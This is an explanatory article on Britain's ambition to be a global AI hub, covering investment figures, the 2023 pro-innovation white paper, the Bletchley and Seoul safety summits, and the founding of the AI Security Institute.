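# The UK's ambition to be a global AI hub: safety summits, investment and regulation

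## What an AI hub is and why safety and investment can conflict

Since 2021 successive British governments have said that they want the United Kingdom to be a world centre for artificial intelligence (AI). The Conservative government set out this aim in its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and Labour kept that aim after winning power in 2024. Ministers have pursued it partly through international work on AI safety. Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and in the same year founded a state body that tests AI models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers have also long tried to persuade technology companies to invest, open offices and build data centres in Britain.

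Promoting AI safety and attracting investment can help or hinder each other. A reputation for careful testing may make a country an easier place for AI companies to hire, sell and raise money. But testing takes developers time and may reveal reasons to hold a model back, so a government that wants them to build data centres in its country has a motive not to make testing compulsory. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), places the UK's policy between the European Union's more cautious approach and that of the United States, which has been less willing to act on the risks.

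An AI hub is a country where people research, build, finance, test and use AI on a scale that matters internationally. Those activities need not go together. A country can have many researchers but few chips, or run its offices on AI built elsewhere, so Britain's standing depends a good deal on which activity one measures.

### Britain's standing on each part

Two organisations publish figures that compare Britain with the US and China. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) compiles the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

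| Measure | UK | US | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 172 | 1,953 | 161 | Stanford HAI |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $5.9bn | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 1 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 34,370 | 220,520 | not covered | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI compute installed since 2022 | part of the remaining 18% | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |

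Britain does best on the number of new companies, where it ranks second in the world. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found more than 5,800 AI companies, 85% more than two years earlier, with 86,139 jobs and revenue of £23.9 billion. Revenue in 2022 was £10.6 billion, according to the Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence*. The 2024 revenue averages about £4 million a company, so the sector may have many firms but few large ones.

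British officials and trade bodies like to call the country the third-largest AI market in the world. One place where the phrase appears is MFAT's *Opportunities in the UK's fast growing AI market* (2025), a briefing for exporters by New Zealand's foreign ministry, which values that market at over £72 billion. That is three times the revenue in the government's own study, so the two figures must measure different things. Third place is right for private investment, but it is a distant third. Britain drew less than 2% of the world total in 2025, and all the private money that its AI companies have raised since 2013, $34.1 billion, equals about six weeks of American investment at the 2025 rate. (China's figure is too low for a fair comparison, because it leaves out state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.)

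The investment figure counts funding rounds, in which a company sells shares to private investors. A data centre that an American company builds in Britain for its own use is a different kind of investment, so the billions that ministers announce for such projects should not be added to the figure. According to the British Business Bank's *AI dominates UK smaller business equity market with record investment share*, AI companies took a record 44% of the £12.3 billion of equity that smaller British businesses raised in 2025. Many of the larger sums come from abroad. The UK government's *Digital and technologies sector statistics* show that across the digital sector, which includes AI, deals with only foreign investors were about twelve times the size of deals with only British ones.

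The count of one notable model needs careful interpretation. Epoch AI selects models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so its list is not exhaustive. Stanford HAI's ranking of developers also counts models from Google DeepMind, the UK's best-known AI laboratory, under Google, which had 12 that year. Even so, these counts do not show a British-owned developer at the frontier, the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

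Talent is a stronger point for Britain, though less so than British ministers tend to imply. India and Germany each have more AI authors and inventors than Britain, which has about 50 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the US and 110 in Switzerland. However, 51% of Britain's AI authors and inventors hold a doctorate, the highest share of any country in the count.

Compute is probably the weakest part. All countries other than the US and China share the remaining 18%, and ownership is about as concentrated as location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which used a different method, estimated that the US had about three quarters of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%. Clusters are hard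 to count because owners often don't disclose them, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its own dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity. But the two estimates of the American lead are close enough that better data would be unlikely to overturn it. Industrial electricity also costs three times as much in Britain as in the US, which planning reform can't fix quickly.

Figures on the use of AI depend heavily on the survey. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) surveyed 3,503 British businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in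 the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use it. Nine in ten of those executives had seen no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firm over three years. Neither survey ranks Britain against other countries. A country's rank in using AI can also differ from its rank in building it. The US leads in building AI but is only 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28%.

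Britain's claim to a leading place is most convincing in testing expertise, though this is harder to count. AISI was the only body outside the US to receive early access to the Mythos models of the American developer Anthropic, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a commentary written as Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. AISI also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by over thirty governments. Cavanaugh and Singer add that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people, who test, audit and certify AI systems, has grown up around AISI. The number may well be right, but it is doubtful that AISI caused the growth, because the government published a plan for a private assurance industry in 2021, two years before AISI existed.

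### Developers outside British jurisdiction

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have their headquarters in the US, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have theirs in China. This matters for regulation because a state can enforce its law only over people and events within its jurisdiction. British law applies to an office in London, a data centre in Northumberland and a product on sale to British customers. It has little power over a company that trains a model in Texas and has not yet offered it to anybody in Britain. Parliament could still make safety tests a condition of selling the model in the country. The developer would then have to comply or stay out, and the larger the market, the more it would lose by staying out.

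That choice is easier for a developer to make about Britain than about the EU. Ritchie and colleagues say Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

Google DeepMind is an awkward case because it started in London in 2010 but has had an American owner, Google, since 2014. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company has its headquarters and the country where its work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity in the country accounts for one. Companies based in Vietnam hold one position, while activity there accounts for four. Neither kind of tie by itself gives a government control. DeepMind's researchers are in Britain and must obey British law, but its American parent can decide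 where to train a model, where to release it first and how many people to keep in London.

### Promises, guidance and law

A government that wants influence over AI developers can ask for it, work through existing regulators, or legislate. For example, British officials might want to find out, before a new model's release, whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Under a voluntary arrangement, officials ask an AI developer for access to its model. The developer may agree, but may also decide how long the testers get and which version they see. If it refuses, officials can do little more than complain in public. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are voluntary promises of this kind. Their main advantage is that they can cover a laboratory in California as easily as one in London.

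Guidance from existing regulators explains how the rules they already enforce apply to AI. These regulators include Ofcom for communications, the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, and a competition authority. Each has legal powers in its own field. The financial regulator, for example, could ask a bank how it uses the new model and penalise the bank for using it badly. But none of these regulators is responsible for the general safety of an unreleased model, so the officials in the example would still need the developer's consent. Since 2023, British policy, which ministers call the "pro-innovation" approach, has relied on such guidance for the uses of AI and on voluntary promises for the development of frontier models.

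Statutory powers come from an Act of Parliament, which could require a developer to submit its model for testing and let a regulator fine it or take it to court if it refused. Ritchie and colleagues favour such a law, with a flexible regulator that would hold the most advanced development to broad principles rather than detailed rules. The law would still face the problem of jurisdiction, but a company with staff, customers or servers in Britain would risk harm to its business there if it refused to comply.

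An AI law can stall at several points on its way through the British system. A white paper is a non-binding document in which the government sets out a policy, often with a consultation, before it drafts any law. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads, opens each session of Parliament and lists the bills (proposed laws) that ministers intend to introduce. Ministers can fail to introduce a bill promised in the speech. They can also introduce one that was left out, though an omitted bill usually has to wait. A bill becomes an Act once both Houses of Parliament pass it and the monarch assents.

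Select committees operate outside this sequence. They are cross-party groups of members of the Commons or the Lords who take evidence and publish recommendations. The government normally replies but can reject the recommendations. The committees can still influence the debate, and their reports are a good record of what politicians knew and when. In 2016, for instance, the Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted careful scrutiny of AI systems but thought further study should come before regulation.

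### Three claims to test

People who argue about Britain's ambition usually rely on one of three claims about cause and effect.

Ministers have an obvious interest in believing that a reputation for safety attracts companies and capital. In *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then in charge of AI policy, announced a new AI assurance profession alongside the investment figures. If the claim is true, companies should give AISI or British rules as a reason for coming, and should put safety staff, and perhaps other staff, near the institute. Investment should also have grown faster after 2023 than in similar countries without such an institute. Growth alone is weak evidence, because investors put large sums into AI almost everywhere. DeepMind was already in London, and Google had bought it, years before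 Britain had any reputation for safety, which suggests that researchers can attract a company without one.

*The wish for investment keeps rules light.* Evidence for this would include bills that ministers delay or narrow while they negotiate with companies, official papers that give growth or competitiveness as the reason, and company requests that turn up in policy. The absence of a law is not enough, because a government may hold back when it does not yet know what to regulate. The 2016 committee advised waiting, and that was before Britain had a strategy to become an AI superpower. Closeness to industry does not prove that industry got its way either. In November 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disclosed that a £400 billion estimate of AI's benefit to the economy came from a report that Google had commissioned, as Stan (2026) recounted in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from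 a Google report*. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030. The episode shows that ministers took their estimate of AI's benefit from a company with a stake in the policy. Showing that they also went easier on that company would require evidence about the rules themselves.

*Dependence on foreign models limits what a British law can achieve.* If so, we would expect developers to delay or withhold products when Britain makes demands, AISI to lose access when relations with a company or with Washington worsen, and any laws that pass to fall mainly on British users of AI. The claim would look weaker if foreign developers obeyed British rules they disliked in order to keep British customers. Worry about dependence has grown. In September, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reported a warning about reliance on a handful of foreign companies.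 A month later, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reported another warning, which urged ministers to invest in domestic firms. Both warnings concern who supplies the technology, and neither settles whether a supplier would refuse a British testing requirement. A good customer also has some bargaining power.

Safety work and light rules could both attract developers, who might value AISI precisely because it offers expert testing without legal force. It is harder to tell whether a government is not legislating because it fears losing investment or because it thinks a British law would fail, since the result is the same. The best way to find out is to look at matters where Britain plainly has jurisdiction, such as the planning of data centres on its own land or the use of British authors' work to train models in Britain, and see whether ministers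 are any firmer with companies on those matters.

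## 2017 to mid-2023: a national strategy and a decision not to write an AI law

British ministers wanted the country to lead in AI before they spoke of making it an AI superpower. In 2017 Theresa May's government published an industrial strategy that named AI and data as one of four fields in which the country could lead the world. The *AI Sector Deal*, a package of support agreed with companies and universities in April 2018, promised to make Britain "a global centre for AI and data-driven innovation" by investing in research, skills and "regulatory innovation".

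Ministers described the deal as worth almost £1 billion. Up to £603 million was new money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. In its press release, the UK government (2018) put the new private investment at almost £300 million and promised 1,000 new PhD places. The deal also listed investments by "AI powerhouses", but the list is a poor guide to how much AI investment Britain was attracting, because some of the investments had little to do with AI. Amazon's entry, for example, counted all 24,000 of its British staff and two planned warehouses.

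The deal set up an AI Council of outside experts, an Office for AI inside government and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. These bodies could advise or coordinate but not give orders to companies. Ministers also did not plan a general AI law, and they had independent support for that position. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had advised against overarching regulation in 2017, and a House of Lords committee on AI agreed in April 2018. Neither was responsible for attracting investment, nor was the Commons committee that had advised waiting in 2016. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Lords committee also proposed that Britain host a global summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019.

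### The 2021 strategy

Boris Johnson's government raised the ambition with its *National AI Strategy* (2021). Ministers promised to invest in the people, data, compute and finance that AI developers need, to spread the use of AI to every sector and region, and to govern the technology well. They treated good governance as part of what Britain could offer investors. The business and digital secretaries wrote that they intended to build "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world", and another passage set the goal of the most trusted one. The strategy also promised a consultation on making it easier to use copyright works in AI development, which led to a contested proposal in 2022.

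On regulation, the strategy was more open-minded than the slogans suggest. Officials gave four reasons for leaving AI to the regulators of each sector:

- It is hard to say where the harm done by AI ends and the harm done by other software begins.
- Uses of AI differ so much that somebody would have to settle the details case by case, even under a general law.
- Regulators had already begun to act, and could move faster than a government drafting rules for the whole economy.
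- AI was changing alongside other things, such as mobile working and the power of large platforms, and its own effect was hard to separate out.

None of these reasons depends on attracting investment, and they are fairly good ones for ordinary uses of AI. The UK government also admitted that regulators might contradict one another, that their duties might overlap and still leave gaps, and that they might think about AI too narrowly, for instance as a matter of data protection alone. Officials promised to publish a white paper in early 2022 and to test the approach against two alternatives: removing existing rules, or adding principles or rules that cover every sector.

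Near the end of the strategy, ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) whose aims did not match human ones. They asked the Office for AI to coordinate work on assessing that risk. Concern about extreme risks was therefore official policy two years before Rishi Sunak took it up, but ministers set no rules to address them.

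The white paper came more than a year late, after Johnson had resigned and Liz Truss had spent 49 days in office. In the meantime, Johnson's ministers published a shorter paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, wrote in its foreword that getting regulation right would be "a source of international competitive advantage". According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers used the paper to ask regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures.

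### The 2023 white paper

On 29 March 2023, Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply. The right-hand column below illustrates each principle with software that shortlists job applicants.

| Principle | What the government wanted | In a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Systems work reliably and resist attack, and somebody keeps checking the risks | The software scores identical applications identically, and outsiders cannot tamper with it |
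| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and how it reaches decisions | Applicants know that software sorts them, and broadly on what grounds |
| Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | The software does not mark applicants down for their sex or race |
| Accountability and governance | Somebody is clearly responsible for the system | The company can say who answers for the shortlist |
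| Contestability and redress | People can challenge a harmful decision | A rejected applicant can ask for a review |

Each regulator was to decide what the principles meant in its own field and publish guidance, jointly with others where their fields overlapped. A team in central government would watch for new risks, look for gaps and check whether the system worked. The government would not create a new AI regulator or give existing regulators new powers.

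The principles had no legal force, so a regulator could not penalise a company merely for ignoring one. The white paper stated that the approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators later, "when parliamentary time allows", to have "due regard" to the principles. The duty would have bound regulators rather than companies, and ministers reserved the right to drop it if they found the system worked without it.

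The UK government defended its decision not to legislate partly on practical grounds, arguing that AI was changing quickly, that guidance is easier to revise than an Act, and that regulators know their own sectors. Ministers also gave commercial reasons throughout. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses", and that the approach would be "a strong incentive" for foreign AI companies to set up in Britain. Officials recorded that industry strongly favoured starting without legislation. They also cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, which warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation.

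The principles gave companies less certainty than a clear law would have, because each regulator could decide how to interpret them and whether to apply them. Ministers had offered them as a remedy after companies told officials that they could not tell which rules in the existing patchwork of laws applied to them. The main benefit to companies was avoiding the cost of complying with a new law. A planned "sandbox", in which regulators would advise companies on getting a new product to market, offered more practical help. The financial regulator's sandbox had worked with more than 800 businesses and had sped up their route to market by an estimated 40% on average.

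### A hiring tool and the model beneath it

The white paper gives the example of a fictional recruitment company whose software draws up shortlists from application forms. Such software may learn from past hiring decisions, and if employers used to pass over certain groups, it may do the same. The Information Commissioner's Office would have an interest in it, as would the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees discrimination law, and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which oversees recruitment agencies.

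Under the plan, these bodies would write joint guidance. It could cover what information the company should give applicants, what checks it should make on its suppliers, and how it should look for bias and handle complaints. If the software still discriminated, an applicant could rely on the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law, as before. This arrangement is workable for a company that builds and runs its own software, if the three bodies have the staff and write the guidance.

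Now suppose the company built its tool on a large language model bought from an American developer, and the bias comes from the model. The regulators can act against the recruitment company, but it may be unable to inspect or repair the model, and the developer does no recruiting itself. The Information Commissioner might have questions about personal data in the training material, but no British regulator would be responsible for the model as a whole. The same fault could also appear in a bank's lending software and a hospital's triage system, each under a different regulator.

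The UK government acknowledged that no single regulator was likely to cover large language models, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It nevertheless called specific regulation of such models "premature", because it might stifle innovation, slow the adoption of AI and distort the British industry. It also warned that placing too much responsibility on the models' developers would hamper innovation. The white paper mentioned one stronger measure, a legal duty to report models above a certain size, possibly measured by the compute used in training. Ministers asked for views on this duty but did not propose it.

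This is the clearest early evidence that the wish to be a hub shaped the rules. The four reasons from 2021 apply to the uses of AI and don't explain why the makers of general-purpose models should have no duties of their own. Officials said that researchers had not agreed on how such models work or what risks they pose, which is a fair reason for caution. But they mostly cited the effect on innovation and industry as their reason for not acting.

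### The EU's draft law

The EU, by contrast, was writing an AI law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament was still amending it in the spring of 2023. The draft set legal requirements for uses of AI according to their risk. LRN, a compliance training company, described these requirements as mandatory duties on developers and deployers of AI across all sectors. The Commission's draft classed software that screens job applications as high-risk, so its supplier would have had to assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, whereas in Britain the same supplier would have had guidance to follow.

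The first draft of the EU's AI Act, like the British plan, dealt mainly with uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose systems, who would have to give information to the companies building on them. Legislators later added a class for models that pose "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. British ministers had only asked for views on a similar measure.

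An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so Britain would have had to apply the Act if it had stayed in the EU. Leaving allowed ministers to choose, and Donelan presented the white paper as a use of that freedom. Sanchez-Graells described the policy in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* as an attempt to diverge from the EU's plans. But Britain had preferred to rely on sector regulators since 2018, when it was still a member, so Brexit made the difference possible but was not its main cause. The freedom was also limited, because a British company that sold AI in the EU would still have to comply with the Act there, so the white paper contains a good deal about making the two systems compatible.

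### Objections in 2023

Critics mostly accepted that existing regulators should play a part, but doubted that they could manage with principles alone. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had warned in 2022 that regulators lacked expertise, money and coordination. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in its July 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK* that large parts of the economy had no regulator or only partial coverage. Its examples included recruitment, although the white paper had used a recruitment company to show how well the plan would work.

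Lawyers at the University of Bristol challenged the government's claims that its model was balanced, proportionate and agile, and that its principles would improve on the existing patchwork. Sanchez-Graells summarised their submission in *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*.

In Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones called the plan "toothless exhortation" and said it failed to regulate AI development where no regulator existed. He had chaired the Lords committee that opposed a general AI law in 2018, so his criticism suggests that some people who once agreed with ministers had changed their minds. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe, instead of leaving users to prove harm.

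Some regulators had also told the government that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles. Ministers responded with the possible "due regard" duty, central monitoring and a promise to legislate if the evidence called for it. These measures addressed regulators' doubts about their powers, but not the lack of a regulator for some developers. In February 2024, in its formal reply to the consultation, the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but it proposed none for the time being.

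### From March to June 2023

The white paper appeared as AI was becoming a subject of everyday conversation. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. GPT-4, a more capable model, came out two weeks before the white paper. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything larger than GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur.

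The government's main response that spring was still industrial. It gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, based on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies can adapt. The taskforce was meant to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the wide use of safe and reliable models, as part of a plan to make Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030.

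In May the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic met Sunak. Ritchie and colleagues report that they discussed how severe the risk to human survival was, and that the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. On 30 May all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the field who had just left Google so he could speak freely, signed it too. The following week Sunak announced on a visit to the US that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, according to The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*.

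On 12 June, 75 days after the white paper, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. He began by saying that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He also offered to make Britain "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation" (UK government, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*). He referred to the warnings from AI's pioneers and concluded that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety" (quoted in City A.M., *Rishi Sunak*).

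The emphasis changed between March and June mainly because different people were giving the warnings. The heads of the companies that Britain most wanted to attract now said publicly that their own technology might be catastrophic, and they had asked the prime minister to take a lead. Sunak could therefore take up safety without seeming hostile to the industry. New technology alone does not explain the change, because ChatGPT was already four months old when the white paper appeared, and officials had discussed large language models in it at length. They had also mentioned risks to human existence as an example of unlikely but serious dangers that a central team should monitor.

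A summit also suited the ambition to be a hub. Britain could not match American spending on models, but it could bring governments and companies together while placing little burden on investors. These advantages do not mean that Sunak's concern was insincere, and he backed it with money and people. In June he turned the taskforce's work towards safety and put it under Hogarth, who had signed the letter calling for a pause and had written in favour of slowing the race to build general AI. The £100 million that ministers had announced for national capability paid for the team that later became AISI.

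The policy on legislation changed much less. Sunak announced in the speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain access to their models for research and safety purposes, as Mobile World Live reported, but the arrangement was voluntary. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), read the speech as a continued move away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation. That was true of the subjects Sunak chose to discuss, but premature as a forecast of legislation. In October, shortly before the summit, he said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

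## November 2023 to May 2024: the Bletchley and Seoul summits

Sunak gave his reasons for not legislating in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. According to Ritchie and colleagues, he doubted that ministers could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. City A.M. reported that he also said encouraging innovation had "historically" been the right approach for Britain. He complained that only the companies building frontier models tested them, and argued that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". To address this, he proposed a state testing body and international agreements, neither of which needed an Act of Parliament.

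ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* described firms across the sector asking for clarity and oversight, so the hands-off approach did not simply reflect industry demand.

### Who went to Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including the US, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, along with leading AI companies. Before the summit, officials had encouraged these companies to publish their safety policies, as ministers reported in a written statement to Parliament.

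The hardest decision was whether to invite China. Critics of Beijing in the Conservative Party opposed an invitation. Sunak's team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, but did not know whether Beijing would accept. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the main declaration, which Ritchie and colleagues call the first joint commitment on AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

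China joined in describing the danger but had no role in the arrangements for testing AI models. On the second day, a smaller group made up of Britain, nine other countries, the EU and ten companies discussed testing without China. The UK government's record of that session refers to national security and to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests", which may explain China's absence.

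The organisers also kept the subject narrow. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the aim as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. This focus suited Britain, a host with limited influence, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and most British AI businesses would be unaffected by anything the summit agreed. It also meant that discrimination, workplace surveillance and job losses were not the main topics.

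Experts told Computer Weekly, in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, that the prime minister was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm that AI was already doing. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko argued that extrapolations about AI's future are often no better than random. Unions complained that light regulation was failing to protect workers from exploitation, according to the Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023).

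The unions had a good case, mainly because of the government's policy outside the summit. A meeting about extreme risks need not cover hiring software if another policy does, but Britain's other policy was the 2023 white paper, whose principles had no legal force.

### The declaration and the testing agreement

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, all the countries recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or a failure to control them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ. They also accepted that companies developing unusually powerful models have "a particularly strong responsibility"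 for making them safe.

The declaration was not binding. Its verbs are "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and its only deadline was a plan to meet again in 2024. Governments acknowledged bias, privacy and fairness, but mostly referred these issues to existing international bodies. Although the text was about catastrophic risk, governments also agreed to consider the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. This wording reflected the influence of the host, since "pro-innovation" was the Sunak government's name for its own domestic policy.

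The testing agreement was more practical. Britain published it as *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair that recorded what participants had agreed but was not a treaty or contract. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to fund public testing teams, work towards common methods and share results where it was safe.

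In the agreement, companies made no specific promise to hand over a model, wait for test results or act on them. The agreement also made the government of the country where a company develops a model responsible for ensuring that tests happen, which for most frontier models meant the US government. Countries where companies only release a model kept their existing responsibility to protect their citizens. Britain therefore gained no special right to test American models, although it had chaired the talks. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

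In the same week as the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required American developers to tell their government when they trained a system more advanced than any that then existed, and to share the results of safety tests. The order was later rescinded, but for a time American officials could demand information that British officials had to request. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on AI companies and nicknamed Sunak "inaction man".

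### A scientific report and a testing institute

The governments at Bletchley also supported a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, to lead it. As in an international scientific assessment, independent experts would collect the evidence so that governments could argue from the same facts. Bengio's group released an interim version in May 2024 and the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026.

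The experts make no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), which introduces one of the report's supplements. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore support the work more easily, and no minister has to accept or reject anything in it.

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Sunak announced the institute in his October speech, and his technology secretary described the change from taskforce to institute to a Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), dated 2 November. The UK government's founding document for AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". AISI's first task was to build a testing process in time for the models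 due in 2024. It inherited the taskforce's £100 million, far more than the EU or the US gave their equivalents.

Ministers now separated safety from the taskforce's original work on national capability. AISI took over safety research and testing. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that DSIT kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability. The split gave the safety researchers a clearer job than the taskforce had, since nobody at AISI was also responsible for building up a British industry, but they were still not independent of ministers who wanted one.

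Ministers set up the institute without legislation, and it had no statutory powers. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, reported that AISI intended its tests as early warnings, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still make release decisions. AISI would publish only selected results and would keep its methods confidential so that companies could not prepare their models for the tests.

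On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the government tripled its planned spending on public AI supercomputers to £300 million. Four weeks later, Microsoft announced that it would spend £2.5 billion over three years on data centres and chips in Britain. Microsoft was expanding its data centres in many countries then, including several with no safety institute, so the timing is only weak evidence that the summit influenced its decision. The supercomputer funding is clearer evidence that ministers regarded safety and national computing capacity as parts of one programme, because they announced the two together.

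### The February 2024 response

In their February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, ministers accepted in principle that frontier developers should face binding rules, a year after calling specific regulation of large language models premature. Ritchie and colleagues quote them as expecting every country to want "targeted mandatory interventions" eventually, covering how companies design, build and release the most capable systems, but ministers still did not propose a bill or give a date for one.

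They offered money and coordination instead. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* puts the total at £100 million, including £10 million to help regulators build expertise. Almost all the rest would go to nine university research hubs and a partnership with the US on responsible AI. Ministers also told the main regulators to publish their AI plans in April, and promised a steering committee to coordinate them.

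Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change of tone but objected that ministers had made legislation depend on how industry behaved and on more consultation. He pointed out that an Act would take a year or longer to pass, about the time ChatGPT had taken to go from niche research to mass use. He did not want Britain to wait for companies to stop cooperating, or for another scandal like that of the Post Office, which had prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers because of faulty software. Lord Clement-Jones thought the regulators still had "no teeth". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued that delay could itself hurt innovation, because businesses would not know what rules to expect.

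Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the Commons science committee, defended the government and accused the EU of legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. Asked what would change his mind, he said companies failing to comply with regulators, or a gap in regulators' powers. This was a more useful answer than most ministers gave, because it can be checked. Such a gap seems to have existed already, since the government had acknowledged in its white paper that no single regulator was likely to cover large language models.

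### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea jointly chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders from the same ten countries and the EU that had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing agreed the main text, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign it. The same leaders also adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which supported cooperation between safety institutes. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a wider group of 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

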